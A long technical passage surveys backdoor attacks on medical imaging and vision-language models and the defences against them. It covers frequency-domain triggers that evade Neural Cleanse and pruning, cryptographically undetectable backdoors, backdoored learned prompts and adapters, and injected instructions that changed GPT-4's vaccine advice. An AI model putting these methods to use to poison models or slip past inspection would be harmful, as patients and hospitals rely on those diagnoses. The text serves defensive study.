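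Tamang's square covers 9 of 784 pixels, or 1.1% of the image. On a 2,000×2,000-pixel X-ray, a square covering the same proportion would be over 200 pixels wide, and a reviewer would see it at once. An attacker would prefer a smaller or fainter mark, which might leave a weaker trace in the activations. Real X-rays also contain harmless marks, such as letters showing left and right, and clustering might separate images by those rather than by the attacker's mark.

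Tamang tested only this one trigger and made no attempt to evade the detectors. Other researchers have designed triggers to evade detection, for example by hiding them in an image's frequency pattern. The study is a preprint by a single researcher. Tamang intends the software for hospital security teams, citing health-sector guidance on model poisoning, but has not tested whether those teams can use its reports.

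The code is public, so a hospital could run the experiment on its own data. It would mark and relabel a few hundred X-rays in a separate copy of its training set, train a model on that copy and count how many of the marked images the program found. Repeating this with fainter marks would show how faint a trigger the methods can detect on the hospital's images. A run on the unmarked training set would give a false-alarm count, provided that set contained no poisoned images.

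## Inspecting a trained diagnostic model for a hidden trigger

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need the training set. A hospital that has only the model file and its own patients' images has to try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, without knowing whether one exists.

### A trigger spread over the whole image

Many backdoor experiments use a small patch as the trigger, but *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a trigger for medical images that has no patch. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The shapes a viewer recognises depend mostly on the phase. FIBA leaves the phase alone and mixes some of the low-frequency amplitudes of an unrelated photograph into the medical image. This slightly changes the broad pattern of light and shade but leaves every mole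 or tumour where it was.

The team tested the attack on three public datasets.

| Task | Data | Intended effect of the trigger | Clean performance, without → with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions | 25,331 images, eight diagnoses | Any lesion becomes actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin | 86.2% → 85.4% accuracy | 99.5% of images |
| Outlining kidney tumours | CT scans of 210 cases | Tumour becomes healthy kidney | 56.2% → 54.5% overlap with the true outline | 71.4% of tumour pixels |
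| Finding image artefacts in endoscopy | 2,147 video frames | Artefact becomes a surgical instrument | 19.4 → 19.5 average precision | 16.6% of marked artefacts |

On skin images, FIBA was no stronger than a plain white patch, which succeeded 99.9% of the time. Its advantage appeared on kidney scans, where the patch relabelled 59.0% of tumour pixels and a trigger that warps the image relabelled 21.7%. The endoscopy attack mostly failed. The poisoning rates were high, at 10% for skin, 20% for endoscopy and 30% for kidneys, so these results don't show what an insider with a few hundred images could do.

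At first, mixing in photographs the attacker had not chosen set off the backdoor 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues then added decoys, training images that carried other photographs' amplitudes but kept their correct labels, and the rate fell to 7%. Without these decoys, an inspector could find the backdoor by trying a handful of random photographs.

The team ran five existing defences against the skin models.

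| Defence | What it does | White patch | FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a class with an unusually small trigger; a score above 2 is an alarm | 2.56 | 1.26 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that ordinary images hardly use | Attack success under 10% with 40% of neurons removed | Attack success over 90% with 80% removed |
| Grad-CAM | Draws a heat map of the regions behind a prediction | Map highlights the patch | Map resembles the clean model's |
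| DF-TND | Measures how far specially built inputs raise a class's score | 60.4 | 6.7 |
| STRIP | Screens inputs while the model is in use | Detected | Missed |

FIBA passed the four tests that have a clear pass mark or a clean model for comparison. The DF-TND result is harder to interpret because the paper gives no score for a clean model, so 6.7 could still be suspicious. Neural Cleanse did poorly in general, missing the warping attack (1.89) and an attack that blends a faint picture into the image (1.68) as well as FIBA, while the clean model scored 0.83. All five defences existed before FIBA, so its designers had the advantage of testing against known defences.

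### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is the best-known example, and is based on the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. A picture of a stop sign normally needs large changes before a model classifies it as a speed limit sign. If the model has a backdoor for "speed limit", a change the size of the trigger is enough for any picture.

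The program takes each class *t* in turn and assumes that it is the attacker's target. It then searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m* to place on clean images. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it:

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

The search adjusts *m* and Δ to make this sum as small as possible over the clean images:

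loss(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ · |*m*|

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's prediction for the altered image, and the loss is large when that prediction is not *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of all the mask values, so it penalizes masks that cover more pixels. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the images with the final pattern to class *t*. It records one mask size per class and checks whether any of them is unusually small.

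For that check it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), here the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. A class with mask size *s* gets the score:

|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the median absolute deviation (MAD) on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A score above 2 marks an outlier, but the program ignores unusually large values.

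Suppose a skin model with eight diagnoses gives mask sizes of 60, 380, 390, 400, 410, 420, 430 and 450 pixels. The median is 405. The distances from it are 345, 25, 15, 5, 5, 15, 25 and 45, and their median is 20. The class with the 60-pixel mask scores 345 / (1.4826 × 20), or 11.6, and the program flags it. The class with the 380-pixel mask scores 0.8.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The reconstructed trigger was usually in the right place but did not always match the original. For one face model, the attacker's trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern of about 311 pixels elsewhere in the image that worked just as well. In a face model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the real target but also wrongly flagged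 23 other people.

The search took about 15 seconds per class on that model, and the paper's upper estimate for a larger network was about nine minutes per class. Searching a diagnostic model with a few classes would therefore take less than an hour, even on the graphics cards of that time.

The search fails to find FIBA's trigger because the mask term penalizes triggers that cover a large area, and FIBA faintly changes every pixel. The change also differs from image to image, so no single pattern reproduces it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still lists large, distributed and image-specific triggers among the cases where such reconstruction can fail.

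A clinic that uses a hosted service doesn't have the model's weights, which the search above needs to work out which way to adjust each pixel. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, a method that needs only query access to the model. It searches through a large set of candidate triggers, such as patches and blended patterns of various shapes, using clean images that amount to less than 1% of the training set. The survey reports nearly perfect detection, but the method can only find triggers that resemble its candidates.

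### Why the outlier rule fails with two classes

Many diagnostic tools have only two answers. For a pneumonia model, the search gives one mask size for "normal" and one for "pneumonia". Call them *a* and *b*, with *a* smaller than *b*. As with SCR on two-class training sets, each value lies exactly one MAD from the median. That distance is (*b* − *a*)/2, so each class scores:

((*b* − *a*)/2) / (1.4826 × (*b* − *a*)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

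With only two masks, the sizes cancel out of the score. A model with masks of 60 and 400 pixels scores 0.67, and so does one with masks of 399 and 400. No backdoor can raise the score to the standard threshold of 2. (If the sizes are equal, the score is 0/0, which is undefined.) A hospital that ran Neural Cleanse on its pneumonia model with the standard settings would get a clean report every time, with no indication that the test could not have flagged the model.

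Three classes are not much better. A clean model could easily produce masks of 300, 380 and 400 pixels. Their median is 380 and their MAD is 20, so the 300-pixel class scores 2.7 and raises a false alarm.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, replaced the comparison between classes with a test of each class on its own. For a pneumonia model it would work as follows:

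1. Take a clean pneumonia X-ray and find the smallest change that makes the model call it "normal".
2. Apply exactly that change to the other pneumonia X-rays and count how many also become "normal".
3. Repeat the search from new random starting points until it adds no more X-rays to the count.
4. Do the same for every pneumonia X-ray and average the shares. If the average is above ½, report "normal" as a backdoor target.

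One way to look for a backdoor is to search for the smallest change to a patient's X-ray that changes the model's diagnosis. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find the trigger, which works on every patient's X-ray, whereas the change found in a clean model is usually specific to that one X-ray.

The cut-off of ½ comes from a short calculation. Take two random pneumonia X-rays, and let *M* be the probability that each one's change also works on the other, and *N* the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − *M* − *N*, the change works in one direction only, and by symmetry half of these go from the first X-ray to the second. The expected share is therefore:

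*M* + ½(1 − *M* − *N*) = ½ + ½(*M* − *N*)

It exceeds ½ exactly when changes that work both ways are more common than changes that work neither way. The cut-off doesn't depend on image size or network type, and the inspector needs no clean model for comparison.

With 20 clean images per class, Xiang and colleagues correctly identified the attack and its targets in 239 of 250 backdoored two-class models. Their search for faint patterns raised no false alarms on 145 clean models, but their search for patches flagged 14 of them. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have to run both searches. If a group of hospitals checked 100 two-class models and one had a backdoor, it should expect about ten false alarms and at most one real one.

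The images were everyday photographs, digits and clothing, so the error rates may differ for X-rays. Medical images of one body part look much more alike than photographs of cats and lorries. An alteration that changes the model's diagnosis for one chest X-ray might do the same for many others even in a clean model, which would push the average above ½. A hospital could check this by running the test on a few pneumonia models it has trained on trusted images.

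Xiang and colleagues found that mask size alone also separated attacked from clean classes, provided that the cut-off came from reference models trained on the same kind of data. If it takes at least 350 pixels to turn pneumonia into "normal" in each of five trusted pneumonia models but only 60 in the vendor's, the comparison is informative even though the vendor's model has only two classes. The reference models should use the same image size and, where possible, the same architecture, because both affect the result.

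### Pruning, and learning from other models

Fine-pruning is meant to disable a backdoor without first checking for one. The defender runs clean images through the model and removes the neurons in the last convolutional layer that hardly respond, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. The defender then trains the model further on clean images to restore the accuracy lost in pruning.

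FIBA's trigger survived pruning, presumably because it acts through neurons that ordinary images also use. Pruning can also reduce accuracy, which fell rapidly when Wang, Yao and colleagues pruned a traffic-sign model. Xiang and colleagues point out that pruning removes neurons even from models with no backdoor and doesn't show whether a model has one. Because pruning changes the model, a hospital would need to validate the pruned version as if it were new.

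Another approach is to train many models, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and then train a detector to tell them apart. The detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) feeds a fixed set of specially designed images to a model and classifies the model by its outputs. The detector in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier directly to the model's weights. Because both methods compare whole models instead of the classes within one model, they can be used on diagnostic tools with only two classes.

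The obstacle is getting enough example models. The weight study concentrated on tasks with at least 40 for each architecture. To copy this, a hospital would have to train dozens of pneumonia models with the vendor's architecture and plant backdoors in a good share of them. The detector would then be trained only on the kinds of backdoor the hospital had thought of planting. It seems more realistic for a regulator or a national laboratory to do this once for many hospitals.

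### Results of the TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of model inspection was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It focused on finished models rather than training data. In successive rounds, research teams submitted detectors that had to sort clean models from backdoored ones on a test server. The rounds began with image classifiers and went on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models. The programme's history lists no medical tasks.

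Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Detectors that analysed weights were faster and did best on small models with plenty of reference models, but the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large networks. Teams had to rework their detectors substantially for each new type of model, so a detector's success on traffic-sign models is weak evidence that it would work on mammogram models.

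From 2022 the programme also covered repair. It scored each attempt by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of clean accuracy kept

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor, the reduction in attack success, is set to 1, so the score measures only the share of accuracy the model kept after the repair.

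In one round for image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The attack still worked on 24% of triggered images, and clean models scored only 0.51 on clean accuracy afterward. A method from the research institute SRI, which adjusts the network's activations as each image passes through, scored 0.97 and reduced attack success to 7%. SRI trained the method on 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered images from each. In a related test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the clean reference images came from another domain.

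A team from Boston University blurred the input images instead, because many triggers consist of sharp, high-frequency detail. Blurring would probably do little against FIBA, whose trigger is in the low frequencies. It could also remove the fine detail in a medical image that a diagnosis depends on.

Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, since a repaired model may still contain part of it. If the hospital can get an untampered model from elsewhere, replacing the compromised model is safer than repairing it.

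### Detectors that draw boxes

Some medical software marks findings with boxes instead of returning one diagnosis per image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) presents DistScan, a method for inspecting models of this kind. In the attacks it covers, the trigger affects the whole scene, making the model miss every object, invent objects that aren't there, or mislabel everything.

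A box-drawing model first produces many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence value, then discards overlapping ones in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan examines the candidates before NMS. It counts how often each class appears among them on clean images and compares these shares with the class shares in the training data. The two should be similar in a clean model, but backdoor training slightly shifts the model's predictions even when no trigger is present. DistScan measures the gap by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and flags the model if the gap exceeds a threshold.

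The team trained 288 models, 216 with backdoors and 72 without, and compared DistScan with two earlier methods. Half the models in each comparison were clean, so a method that labels every model clean would score 50%.

| Method | Average accuracy, YOLOv5 models | Average accuracy, Faster R-CNN models |
|---|---|---|
| DistScan | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| MIA | Not applicable | 68.5% |
| ODSCAN | 50.0% | 50.0% |

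ODSCAN classified every model as clean. It uses trigger inversion and assumes that the trigger is a local, single-coloured patch that turns one particular class into another. DistScan makes no assumption about the trigger, but the main figures somewhat overstate its performance because the team set each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the models under test. DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO photographs, raising the minimum confidence for a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut its accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. In a further test on 360 models with other attacks and architectures, its average AUROC was 0.87.

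Wang, Zhao and colleagues mention medical imaging as a use for object detectors but tested only on two collections of everyday photographs, with 20 and 80 classes. Medical detectors often have far fewer. If a model marks only lung nodules, nodules make up 100% of both its candidate boxes and the labelled objects in its training data. The divergence is then always zero, so DistScan could not flag that model, just as Neural Cleanse could not flag a two-class one. The hospital would also need the vendor to reveal the candidate boxes and each class's share of the labelled training objects. A vendor that had planted a backdoor could report shares that matched the model's output.

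### Pen marks and rulers

An alarm from any of these methods means that a small change has a large effect on the model, not that somebody planned it. Dermatologists often circle a suspicious mole in ink or photograph it beside a ruler. If most of the melanomas in a training set have such marks and most of the harmless moles don't, a model can learn to associate ink or rulers with melanoma. Trigger inversion might then recover something like a row of ruler ticks, and adding it to a picture of a harmless mole would change the diagnosis just as a planted trigger would.

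Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. They note that attackers can exploit them too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found highly effective triggers even for classes that nobody had poisoned. The one for "airplane" looked like an airplane. By analogy, a search on an X-ray model could produce a pale haze over the lung as its trigger for "pneumonia". That haze would be a sign of the disease, not a backdoor or a shortcut. "Normal" has no such sign, so a small pattern that makes the model classify sick patients as healthy deserves more suspicion.

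A pattern's success rate does not help to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked on more than 99% of images in both. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that a class that was not attacked but has very distinctive natural features may look as suspicious as the attacker's target class, so the target no longer stands out.

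The evidence that would tell a shortcut from a planted trigger lies mostly outside the model.

| Check | Accidental shortcut | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pattern occur in ordinary clinical images? | Yes | Often not, though an attacker could choose a ruler |
| Do other developers' models react to it? | Often, if they trained on similar images | Only if they shared the poisoned data or model |
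| How exact must the pattern be? | Many kinds of ruler or ink have some effect | Sometimes only one particular pattern works |
| Which way does the diagnosis move? | The way clinical habits suggest, such as from ruler to melanoma | Whichever way suits the attacker |
| Do the marked training images have correct labels? | Yes, when checked against biopsies | No, except in a clean-label attack |

The label check is the most convincing, but only the vendor can do it or allow someone else to. If 300 training images with a ruler are labelled "harmless" but biopsies found melanoma, a habit the model learned from dermatologists cannot explain the mismatch. Careless labelling still could, so investigators would also want to know who supplied those labels. The exactness of the pattern is weaker evidence, because FIBA's trigger worked with almost any photograph until its designers added decoys.

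A person also has to recognise the pattern the search has found, which can be difficult. One TrojAI team built a program, FEUD, that uses image-generating AI to turn recovered patterns into recognisable pictures. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify each result from eight options, where random guessing would be right about 12% of the time. They recognised a clownfish in 92% of cases and a fork in 85%, but a strawberry in only 17% and an apple in 3%.

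A model that changes its diagnosis because of a ruler in the image is unsafe whether the cause is an accidental shortcut or a planted trigger, and the hospital should stop relying on it for such images. A shortcut calls for better training data, while a planted trigger makes every other model from the same source suspect.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains the model, such as a dishonest vendor or training service, can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find. The paper gives two constructions with different guarantees.

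One type of backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a second circuit to the model that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the diagnosis. Only the attacker, who holds the private key, can slightly alter an X-ray so that it carries a valid signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which most of cryptography depends), no efficient test can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But the extra circuit isn't hidden, so an inspector with the weights might notice it.

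The other construction survives full inspection of the weights and even of the training data, but it covers only simple networks. One example is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> · cos(2π(*g*<sub>i</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>)) )

In honest training, the computer draws the vectors *g*<sub>i</sub> at random and then learns only the output weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. The attacker learns the weights in the same way but draws the *g*<sub>i</sub> from a different distribution, built around a secret vector *k*, so that adding *k* to any input shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the model's output.

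To tell the attacker's *g*<sub>i</sub> from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand even quantum computers. If that expectation holds, the proof rules out every efficient detector, including future ones. One weakness of the attack is that *k* is the same for every input, so anyone who compares one triggered image with its original can copy the trigger.

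The theorem applies to a network whose hidden layer keeps its initial random weights, whereas diagnostic networks usually have many layers, all adjusted by training. It therefore doesn't show that all backdoors are undetectable. The paper left open whether a backdoor can be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy. The proof also doesn't apply to a technician who slips images into an archive. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought that data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, because of the spectral methods.

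Retraining may not help against a dishonest vendor. The paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent, the standard method, never changes its weights. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model would see that the weights had not changed and could ask why. The vendor could instead be required to prove that it ran the agreed training program, but an attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so someone else would have to supply them.

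### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that never try to decide whether a backdoor exists. It compares them to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is wrong about *x* + *y* itself, because the user never has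 it add *x* and *y* directly.

The defender queries the model on random inputs that resemble ordinary cases, instead of on the patient's own case. An attacker could corrupt most of the answers only by making the model visibly inaccurate. The method requires no access to the weights and no assumptions about the vendor.

The technique makes the strong assumption that the correct answers for a disease at least approximately follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the inputs. A risk score based on a few blood values might meet this condition. Diagnosis from X-rays almost certainly doesn't, since adding the pixels of two chest X-rays doesn't produce a third whose diagnosis is the sum of theirs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

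Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to images. The defender runs the model on many copies of an X-ray, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, which makes the average wrong too.

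### What a poisoner cannot hide

An attacker who only supplies poisoned data apparently cannot use cryptography to hide a backdoor the way a dishonest vendor can. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the training labels. The backdoor works only if the model learns that rule from the examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

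Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result applies when a contractor relabels marked X-rays, but not when someone optimises the images themselves in a clean-label attack or edits the weights directly. It also concerns working out the trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a hospital would normally have such inputs only after someone had discovered the attack.

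## Backdoored prompts for medical foundation models and checks during use

A hospital could verify a foundation model's signature, inspect its weights, find nothing wrong, and still install a backdoor through a small add-on, such as a learned prompt, that adapts the model to a particular task. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt can carry a backdoor without any change to the foundation model's weights. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether such a prompt also works on other models and whether a hospital can repair it.

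### How a prompt carries a backdoor

The models in both studies have an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase such as "A histopathology image of" followed by a diagnosis. The program compares the picture with one phrase per diagnosis and picks the closest match. Because the wording affects accuracy, developers often replace the fixed words with numbers that are adjusted in a short training run. This training doesn't change either encoder, and 32 images per diagnosis were enough in these studies. The finished prompt is a list of numbers, so nobody can find a malicious instruction by reading it.

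In the main scenario, a hospital sends a few correctly labelled images to a company and asks for a tailored prompt. The company adds a trigger to some of the images, changes their labels, trains the prompt and sends it back. The hospital's own files never change, so their checksums still match. An attacker could also upload a backdoored prompt to a public repository such as Hugging Face.

The trigger combines a 24×24-pixel patch in the bottom-left corner with faint noise over the whole image. The noise changes each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attacker's program adjusts it together with the prompt. In a test on bowel tissue, the attack success rate was 82.8% with the patch alone, 93.7% with the noise alone and 99.9% with both. The attack changes only 0.1% of the model's parameters.

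Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on two models for chest X-rays (MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP) and two for pathology slides (PLIP and QuiltNet). The table also shows the results after their proposed repair.

| Model, dataset | Clean accuracy: clean prompt → backdoored → repaired | Attack success: backdoored → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% → 81.3% → 83.3% | 99.6% → 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% → 61.0% → 68.0% | 99.5% → 33.4% |
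| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% → 47.2% → 50.5% | 99.1% → 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% → 84.1% → 83.4% | 100% → 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% → 63.6% → 57.7% | 99.9% → 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% → 36.8% → 35.9% | 99.6% → 42.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% → 87.8% → 94.3% | 98.2% → 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 81.1% → 83.4% → 83.7% | 96.4% → 46.6% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 92.0% → 90.2% → 90.7% | 96.8% → 36.9% |
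| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% → 89.3% → 96.2% | 95.5% → 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% → 81.0% → 86.9% | 90.5% → 51.6% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6% → 90.3% → 90.5% | 82.0% → 66.4% |

The backdoor usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The exception was MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy fell by 11 points, which would be obvious to a hospital that had a clean prompt for comparison. The clean-prompt figures come from the 2024 paper, so small differences may reflect the setup. FIBA's trigger, which Feng and colleagues designed for models trained in full, succeeded only 17% to 73% of the time when an attacker planted it through a prompt.

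Both papers give the poisoning rate as 5%, but the 2024 paper's example of 8 in 288 images is 2.8%. In that paper's tests on bowel tissue, a stated rate of 1% gave an attack success rate of 58.6%, and 3% gave 95.2%. The poisoning rate matters less when the attacker is the company that trains the prompt than when it is an insider, because the company can poison as many images as it likes.

### Moving a prompt to another model

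Hospitals use different foundation models, so Khan and colleagues applied each backdoored prompt and its trigger, unchanged, to the other model for the same kind of image. They then compared the result with an attack built for that second model.

Backdoors made for MedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points of attack success on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP. Between the two pathology models, transfer was similar in both directions, weakest on the Kather images of bowel tissue and nearly complete on DigestPath. However, clean accuracy on DigestPath fell substantially after transfer, so a hospital that tested the borrowed prompt on its own slides might well have rejected it for that reason alone.

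### Repairing the prompt

The proposed defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images and keeps the suspect prompt as an example of what to avoid. It minimises:

classification loss − average squared distance between the two prompts' class embeddings

A class embedding is the list of numbers that the text encoder produces for one diagnosis. The second term favors a new prompt that moves these embeddings away from the positions the attacker chose.

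DePLe reduced the average attack success rate across the 12 tests from 96% to 40%. In nine of the tests, its rate was lower than those of four defences that alter the input image, such as blurring and JPEG compression. These alternatives need no training, but some severely reduce accuracy. Pixel deflection, for example, cut PLIP's accuracy on Kather from 87.8% to 25.9%.

A 40% success rate is still far too high for clinical use. Some of it could be ordinary error, since a weak model sometimes picks the target diagnosis anyway, but this can't explain the results on the Kather dataset, which has nine classes. The repaired QuiltNet is wrong on 3.8% of clean Kather images. If its errors are spread evenly over the eight wrong classes, it should pick any one of them about 0.5% of the time. With the trigger, it picked the attacker's class 66.6% of the time.

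A hospital with clean labelled images could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one from scratch. Khan and colleagues report that training without the suspect prompt removed DePLe's gains in clean accuracy, but they give no attack success rate for it. That rate matters because if the trigger still works with a prompt the attacker never touched, the noise is partly exploiting the frozen image encoder, and no new prompt will fully solve the problem. The high attack success rates that remain for QuiltNet suggest this may be happening.

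DePLe changed accuracy on clean images by −5.9 to +7.0 points compared with the backdoored prompt. The experiments ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so a hospital's main effort would be labelling the images and validating the new prompt. Khan and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it, which they leave to future work. They also found that triggered images did not form a single cluster in the image encoder's output, which may make activation clustering less effective against this attack.

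### Every add-on is a separate component

The signature on a foundation model does not verify prompts or adapters that someone else made for it. Adapters are small sets of weights that developers train while the main model stays frozen. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes TrojVLM, an attack that alters only the adapter between an image encoder and a language model. When a photograph contains the trigger, the model produces a normal description with the attacker's text inserted. The tests used everyday pictures.

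Even instructions written in plain language can be hidden from the doctor using a model. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) added malicious instructions that a third-party service could place before a doctor's question. GPT-4's rate of recommending a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 100% to 4%, with no change to the model itself.

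A hospital could record the components of an image model in one deployment entry:

| Component | What the hospital should record |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Supplier, version, hash and signature |
| Adapter | Who trained it, on what data, and for which model version |
| Learned prompt | The same details, plus the order of the diagnoses |
| Written instructions | Full text, author and date of the last change |
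| Approved combination | Hashes of all the above and the validation results |

The last row is needed because an approved prompt can behave differently on another approved model, as the transfer tests showed. Signing each file separately would reveal a swapped prompt, but would not stop someone from combining two genuine files that nobody had tested together.

### Screening each input with STRIP

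A hospital can also look for triggers while the model is in use. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a test that needs only the model's output probabilities and some clean images. Unlike trigger inversion, it checks each new image as it arrives.

The program blends the new image with several clean ones and runs the model on each blend. If the new image is ordinary, blending should change the prediction. If it contains a strong trigger, the trigger still works after blending and the model keeps giving the attacker's answer, so the predictions stay unusually stable.

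For a blend in which the model gives class *i* the probability *y*<sub>i</sub>, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *y*<sub>i</sub>

With two classes, entropy ranges from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when it gives each class 50%. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends. Suppose a pneumonia model receives three X-rays, and the program blends each with four others. The probabilities in this example are invented.

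| New X-ray | Probability of "normal" in the four blends | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, no trigger | 0.90, 0.40, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Pneumonia with trigger | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Healthy lungs, no trigger | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.18 |

For the second blend in the first row, the entropy is −0.40 log₂ 0.40 − 0.60 log₂ 0.60 = 0.97.

The hospital sets the alarm threshold from clean images. If their entropy follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a threshold of 0.70 − 2.33 × 0.20 = 0.23 should flag 1% of clean images. The triggered X-ray and the healthy one both fall below this threshold.

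The formula also measures how confident the model is in each answer, which is slightly different from how stable the answers are. A model that answered "normal" with probabilities of 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01 would have an average entropy of only 0.08, so STRIP would raise an alarm even though the diagnosis changed every time. Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy would give 1, the maximum, and avoid this false alarm.

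Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each of five experiments. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits that carried a small square and none of the triggered photographs or traffic signs. With ten blends per image, the check added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction, a delay that would hardly matter in radiology.

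*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), by another research group, reported weaker results for STRIP. Among images with triggers, it detected 96.3% of photographs, 74.0% of traffic signs and 63.4% of clothing images, and it missed some triggers because they were faint. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP can also fail when a trigger works only on certain classes. An attacker who wanted a skin model to classify melanomas as harmless could train it so that the trigger worked only on melanomas. Blending a triggered melanoma image with pictures of other conditions might then stop the trigger from working, so the predictions would vary as they do for a clean image.

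### X-rays that look alike

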